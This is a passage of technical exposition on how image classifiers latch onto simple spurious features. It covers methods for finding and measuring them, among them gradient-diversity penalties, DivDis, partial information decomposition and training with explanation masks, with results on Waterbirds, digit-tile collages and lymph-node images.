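Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, used collages of four tiles showing a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. Each tile shows one of two things, such as a car or a truck, and in the training data all four tiles match the label. Each of the four test sets keeps that match for a different tile and randomizes the other three. A network that ignores a tile scores about 50% on that tile's test set.

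### Why separately trained networks agree

Teney and colleagues trained 32 networks with different random seeds and repeated the experiment five times. Every network used the handwritten digit and ignored the other tiles. The best network scored 99.7% on the digit test, and no network did noticeably better than chance on the tests for the other tiles. The other tiles were also usable. When only the vehicle matched the label in training, the same kind of network learned to use it and reached about 69%.

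They attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to use the simplest predictive feature and ignore more complicated ones that predict equally well. They measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces the boundary between the classes needs. It needs one if a straight line separates the classes, and two if one class forms a band with the other class on both sides.

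An analyst who compared explanations of these 160 networks would find that they all credit the digit. Averaging the scores over the networks would give the same answer. But the label might really be about the vehicle, in which case every one of the networks has learned the same shortcut. Agreement between retrained models shows which feature the training procedure prefers, and the procedure's preference for simple features has nothing to do with whether they are core. (Disagreement isn't proof of a shortcut either, as the two factories showed.)

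### Penalizing similar gradients

To find the other features, researchers can train several networks together and penalize them for responding to the same inputs. A model's gradient $\nabla f(x)$ lists how steeply its output changes with each feature. Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, penalized the squared cosine of the angle between two models' gradients, and Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, used the same penalty:

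$$\cos^2(\nabla f, \nabla g) = \frac{(\nabla f \cdot \nabla g)^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2\,\|\nabla g\|^2}.$$

The penalty is 1 if the gradients point in the same or opposite directions and 0 if they are perpendicular. It is 0.52 for the models $0.7x_1 + 0.3x_2$ and $0.3x_1 + 0.7x_2$, and 0 for the models $x_1$ and $x_2$. Each network must also fit the labels, so the penalty pushes the networks to fit them in different ways.

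The 2021 study used a simpler penalty, the dot product $\nabla f \cdot \nabla g$, which networks can also reduce by making their gradients smaller. This penalty was enough to find all four tiles, but only with many networks. One reason is that a digit covers many pixels, so two networks can have perpendicular gradients by using different pixels of the same digit. When the researchers trained the networks one after another, each new network moved to another pixel of the digit and none moved to another tile.

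The 2022 method avoids this by learning from unlabeled images how realistic images vary. Pixels rarely change in isolation in real images, so the method penalizes networks whose output is sensitive to such changes. It then fine-tunes each network on the pixels that network responds to most. The table shows the best network's accuracy on each test set.

| Networks | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
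|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 trained separately | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 32 with the 2021 penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 8 with the 2022 method | 99.7% | 90.9% | 81.4% | 67.4% |
| Trained for that test alone | 99.9% | 92.4% | 80.8% | 68.6% |

These figures hold only if someone can pick the right network for each test. The 2022 method also used unlabeled images that included every combination of tiles, including combinations missing from the labeled data.

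Results on real images are more mixed. One task in the 2021 study was to recognize activities such as climbing in photographs whose surroundings differed from those in the training photographs. The penalty raised the best network's accuracy only from 64.9% to 67.1%, and the researchers had used the test photographs to choose the penalty's strength. The 2022 method did better at detecting tumors in microscope images of lymph nodes from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Ordinary training reached 68.4%, while the best result from the full method was 82.5%.

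The best network for one new hospital was usually not the best for another, so someone still had to choose a network for each hospital, though this may not take much data. When Teney and colleagues set aside 1% of the new hospital's images, fewer than 1,000, accuracy on those images predicted accuracy on the rest almost perfectly.

Training models to disagree can also reveal redundancy between features that are both legitimate. Ross and colleagues trained networks to predict deaths in intensive care. High blood levels of creatinine and urea nitrogen are both signs of kidney failure, but ordinary networks linked high creatinine to a slightly lower risk of death, which puzzled the clinicians who reviewed them. When the researchers trained two networks with the penalty, one linked high creatinine to a higher risk, and the other main features were roughly divided between the two. The ordinary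 networks had linked high creatinine to a lower risk because creatinine overlaps with the other signs of kidney trouble. Only two clinicians took part, so this is more an illustration than a test.

### DivDis: disagreement on unlabeled images

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, compare predictions instead of gradients. Their method, DivDis, needs a labeled training set and unlabeled images from the setting where the model will be used, called the target data. It trains one network with several "heads", which are separate final layers that each make their own prediction. Training minimizes

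$$\sum_i L(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \ne j} I(\hat y_i; \hat y_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\bigr).$$

The first term is each head's error on the labeled training data. The second is the mutual information between the heads' predictions $\hat y_i$ and $\hat y_j$ on the target data, which is zero when the two sets of predictions are independent. The third discourages a head from giving nearly all the target images the same label. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance among the three terms.

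Suppose the target data contain equal numbers of all four combinations of bird and background. Two heads that both use the background always agree, so their mutual information is 1 bit. If one head uses the bird and the other uses the background, their mutual information is 0. Rewarding disagreement alone would not work, because one head could use the same feature as the other and give the opposite answer on every target image. DivDis penalizes that solution too, because the mutual information is still 1 bit.

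If bird and background are still correlated in the target data, the penalty applies even to heads that are perfectly accurate. If the two match in 80% of target images, a perfect bird head and a perfect background head would share 0.28 bits of information. The heads could then lower the penalty by becoming less accurate.

Once the heads differ, someone has to choose one:

1. Rank the target images by how much the heads' predictions differ.
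2. Label the few images at the top of the list (16 in most of the experiments).
3. Keep the head that is right most often on those images.

A person can also choose between heads by looking at heatmaps. For images that combined a digit with a car or truck, the heatmaps showed one head using the digit and the other using the vehicle. Anyone who knew the task was about vehicles could have chosen correctly from a single training image, without new labels. But this is an easy case because the two features occupy different parts of the image.

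### How well DivDis works

Lee and colleagues made Waterbirds harder by removing the 240 training images in which bird and background conflict, so that the background predicted the label perfectly. DivDis with two heads reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%. Two separately trained networks together reached 34.8%. Choosing the better one with labeled target images raised this only to 36.0%, since extra labels cannot help much if every candidate uses the same shortcut.

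The 2021 gradient penalty scored 33.4% in this test, but the researchers gave it only two networks, and it had needed many more on the collages. When they ran DivDis with four heads on the collages, it scored 75.1% on house numbers and 66.1% on clothing, but only 53.4% on vehicles, barely better than guessing. A method may miss a usable feature, so an analyst can't conclude from a failed search that the feature is unusable.

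The original Waterbirds data include the 240 conflicting images, so DivDis can be compared there with methods that need some exceptions to learn from. When each method was tuned using group labels for every validation image, the best of these methods slightly outperformed DivDis, 86.7% to 85.6%. Without those labels, DivDis led 81.0% to 62.5%. On a set of celebrity portraits, DivDis scored 55.0% with or without group labels, while the best alternative scored 81.1% with them. On the lymph node images, DivDis scored 90.4%, compared with 82.5% for the 2022 gradient method, though the gradient method had retrained only the network's final classifier.

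### When the features never separate

The plain gradient penalty is misleading when features are exact duplicates. If columns $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, and one model outputs $x_1$ while the other outputs $x_2$, their gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The penalty is then 0, so the models look as different as possible, yet they make the same prediction in every row. This problem was recognized both by Ross and colleagues and in the 2022 study. One remedy is to compare only the part of each gradient that lies along realistic changes to the inputs. Here the only realistic change moves both columns together, and both models respond to it equally, so the penalty becomes 1. No choice of weights for the two columns can lower it while the models still fit the data.

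DivDis has the same limit by design. Lee and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if they agree on all the target data. If the columns $x_1$ and $x_2$ are identical in the target data too, a head that uses $x_1$ and a head that uses $x_2$ always agree there. The heads can then differ only by using some other feature or by making mistakes. If they don't differ, the choice between the columns doesn't affect predictions on that target data, although it could still matter in a third setting.

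In factory B, the night shift's column matched the crack sensor's column in all the old records. Once the factory assigned metal to shifts at random, the two columns would differ in some new records, even before anyone knew which parts would break. DivDis could use those records to separate a head that relies on the sensor from one that relies on the shift. The factory could then wait to see whether a few of the parts the heads disagreed on broke, and keep the head that predicted them correctly.

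### Dividing information into unique and shared parts

An analyst may also want to know, before training anything, how strongly a dataset encourages a model to use the background. Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*, propose a measure. Let $F$ be the core features (the bird), $B$ the spurious ones (the background) and $Y$ the label. Partial information decomposition splits what $F$ and $B$ together reveal about $Y$ into four parts:

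$$I(Y; F, B) = U_F + U_B + R + S.$$

- $U_F$ and $U_B$ are unique information, available from only one of the two.
- $R$ is redundant information, available from either.
- $S$ is synergistic information, available only from the two together.

Identical columns have only redundant information. Income and spending have mostly synergistic information about saving.

The parts also satisfy $I(Y;F) = U_F + R$ and $I(Y;B) = U_B + R$, so defining one of them fixes the rest. The definition that Halder and colleagues use is

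$$U_B = \min_Q I_Q(Y; B \mid F),$$

where $Q$ ranges over all joint distributions that preserve the relation between $Y$ and $F$ and the relation between $Y$ and $B$. In words, $U_B$ is the least that the background could add to the bird, given how well each predicts the label on its own. It is zero exactly when adding random noise to $F$ could produce a substitute that predicts $Y$ just as $B$ does.

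Suppose half the birds are waterbirds, the bird's appearance indicates the right label in 90% of images and the background does so in 95%. Each is equally reliable for both classes, and their errors are independent. With $H(p)$ as the entropy of a yes-or-no event of probability $p$, the information in each is

$$I(Y;F) = 1 - H(0.10) = 0.531 \text{ bits}, \qquad I(Y;B) = 1 - H(0.05) = 0.714 \text{ bits}.$$

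Flipping the background's prediction at random in about 5.6% of images would lower its accuracy to 90%, the same as the bird's. The bird therefore has no unique information, and all of its 0.531 bits are redundant. The background has $0.714 - 0.531 = 0.183$ bits of unique information. Together, the two give 0.829 bits, so the remaining 0.115 bits are synergy.

The bird and the background make their errors on different images, even though 0.531 bits of their information about the label are redundant. In the 14% of images where they disagree, the bird is right about a third of the time. If their errors overlapped, the 0.531 bits would stay the same and only the synergy would change, because $U_B$ and $R$ depend only on how each feature separately relates to the label.

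Halder and colleagues use $U_B$ to measure spuriousness because a positive value means that the core features cannot fully replace the background, so using the background can improve a model's predictions. In the example, the background is so predictive that the best possible classifier with both features is right in 95% of images, exactly as often as one that uses the background alone. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore see no benefit from including the bird.

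### What the measure found in Waterbirds

In the original Waterbirds data, the background had 0.167 bits of unique information, and a network trained on those data had a worst-group accuracy of 29.75%. Balancing the four groups reduced the unique information to 0.0001 bits and raised worst-group accuracy to 86.60%. When the researchers also made every background half land and half water, unique information fell to 0.00007 bits and worst-group accuracy rose to 92.99%.

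Values of unique information do not compare well between datasets. Halder and colleagues also tested images with a digit above a car or truck, where the digit was the spurious feature. In the more biased version of this dataset, the digit still had 0.246 bits of unique information after balancing, more than the background had in the original Waterbirds data. Yet the network's worst-group accuracy was 86.94%, about three times as high as on the original Waterbirds.

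The estimates also miss most of the information in the birds. To make the calculation possible, the method sorts bird images and background images into clusters and uses only the cluster labels. For the balanced data, it finds about 0.012 bits of information in the bird, unique and redundant combined, but a network that is right in at least 86.6% of each group must have at least 0.43 bits about the bird's type. The clusters probably reflect properties such as overall color more than the details that distinguish species. Halder and colleagues also warn that small changes in a dataset can greatly affect the estimates.

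Even a perfect estimate of redundancy would not predict which feature a network uses. In the collages, each tile alone determines the label, so all the information about the label is redundant. Every ordinary network still used the digit, because it was simpler.

Someone also has to specify which features are core, because the formula treats $F$ and $B$ alike. It would give the background the same 0.183 bits in a task where the background was the core feature. Halder and colleagues acknowledge that separating the two sets of features isn't always straightforward. They could do it for Waterbirds because the dataset includes an outline of each bird.

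### The cost of giving up a spurious feature

A model that stops using a spurious feature usually becomes less accurate where the correlation still holds. Teney and colleagues explain that a bird's shape is more often ambiguous than a blue background, so a network that uses shape makes more errors on familiar kinds of photographs. In the example above, accuracy would fall from 95% to 90%. In a new setting where the background is random, the shortcut's accuracy would fall to 50%. If a share $p$ of future images comes from the new setting, the two are equally accurate when

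$$0.95(1-p) + 0.50p = 0.90,$$

which gives $p = 11\%$. Below that share, the shortcut gives more correct answers overall. But its errors all fall on birds in unusual places, and someone who wants a classifier for exactly those birds would not accept the trade.

The loss of accuracy can be far larger. If the goal of the collage task is to classify vehicles, a network that stops using the digit falls from 99.7% accuracy on familiar images to about 69%. Some of this drop comes from the small network and the blurry, shrunken photographs rather than the vehicles themselves. Avoiding only the digit might not help, since a network that tends to learn simple features would probably use the house number or the clothing next.

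How the developer removes the feature also matters. In Waterbirds, only 240 training images have a background that conflicts with the bird. Discarding matching images until they no longer outnumber the conflicting ones would leave 480 images, a tenth of the data. Mixing the backgrounds keeps every image, but it requires cutting out each bird and already knowing that the background is the problem.

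### Training on reasons as well as labels

In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) tell the network which part of the image matters. One of their tasks is to distinguish indigo buntings from blue grosbeaks, two blue songbirds that look alike except that the grosbeak has a larger beak. Each training photograph with a visible beak comes with a mask, a small square that marks the beak.

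Earlier methods added a penalty to the training loss whenever a network's attributions differed from the mask. Tao and Shokri argue that attributions are an unreliable guide to what a network uses, and that the penalty and the label loss can pull the weights in opposite directions. Their method alternates between two steps. The first is ordinary training on the labels. The second shows the network the photograph $x$ and a copy $x'$ in which only the beak is visible, and reduces

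$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\operatorname{softmax} f(x')\,\|\,\operatorname{softmax} m(f(x))\bigr).$$

Here $f$ is the part of the network that turns an image into internal features, softmax rescales those features to add up to 1, and $m$ is an extra layer. This step trains only $m$ to make the features of the whole photograph resemble those of the beak alone, which filters out the rest of the photograph before the network makes its prediction.

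To test the method against shortcuts, they added a red square to the training photographs of one species and a green square to those of the other. On test photographs without the squares, networks trained with masks averaged 87.8%, compared with 69.8% for networks trained on labels alone and 73.3% for an earlier method that penalizes gradients.

The networks trained on labels alone did no better without the squares, so the squares did no measurable harm. These networks averaged 68.4% on the ordinary photographs, while networks trained with masks averaged 86.0%. The gain of about 18 points is therefore mostly evidence that masks help when there are only 60 training photographs, rather than that they prevent shortcuts.

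Simple drawings of foxes and cats are a better test, because there the planted squares did harm the networks' accuracy. With 1,000 training drawings, the squares lowered accuracy on clean drawings from 83.7% to 60.1% for networks trained on labels alone, and from 90.3% to 72.8% for networks trained with masks. Training with masks made the drop smaller, but most of it remained. Tao and Shokri acknowledge that their method can't force a network to use only the right reasons.

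Masks also made retrained networks agree more often. Two networks trained on the songbird photographs gave the same answer 87% of the time with masks and 58% without. This consistency is more reassuring than the agreement between the collage networks because it came partly from the masks rather than from simplicity alone.

Tao and Shokri estimate that drawing a mask costs about 3.6 cents per image, three times as much as a label. They think masks are worth the price because a network trained with them needs far fewer images. But whoever draws a mask must already know which features should determine the label. Tao and Shokri learned about the beaks from a birdwatching website, whereas the researchers who compiled the breast cancer signatures had no such guide to which genes mattered.
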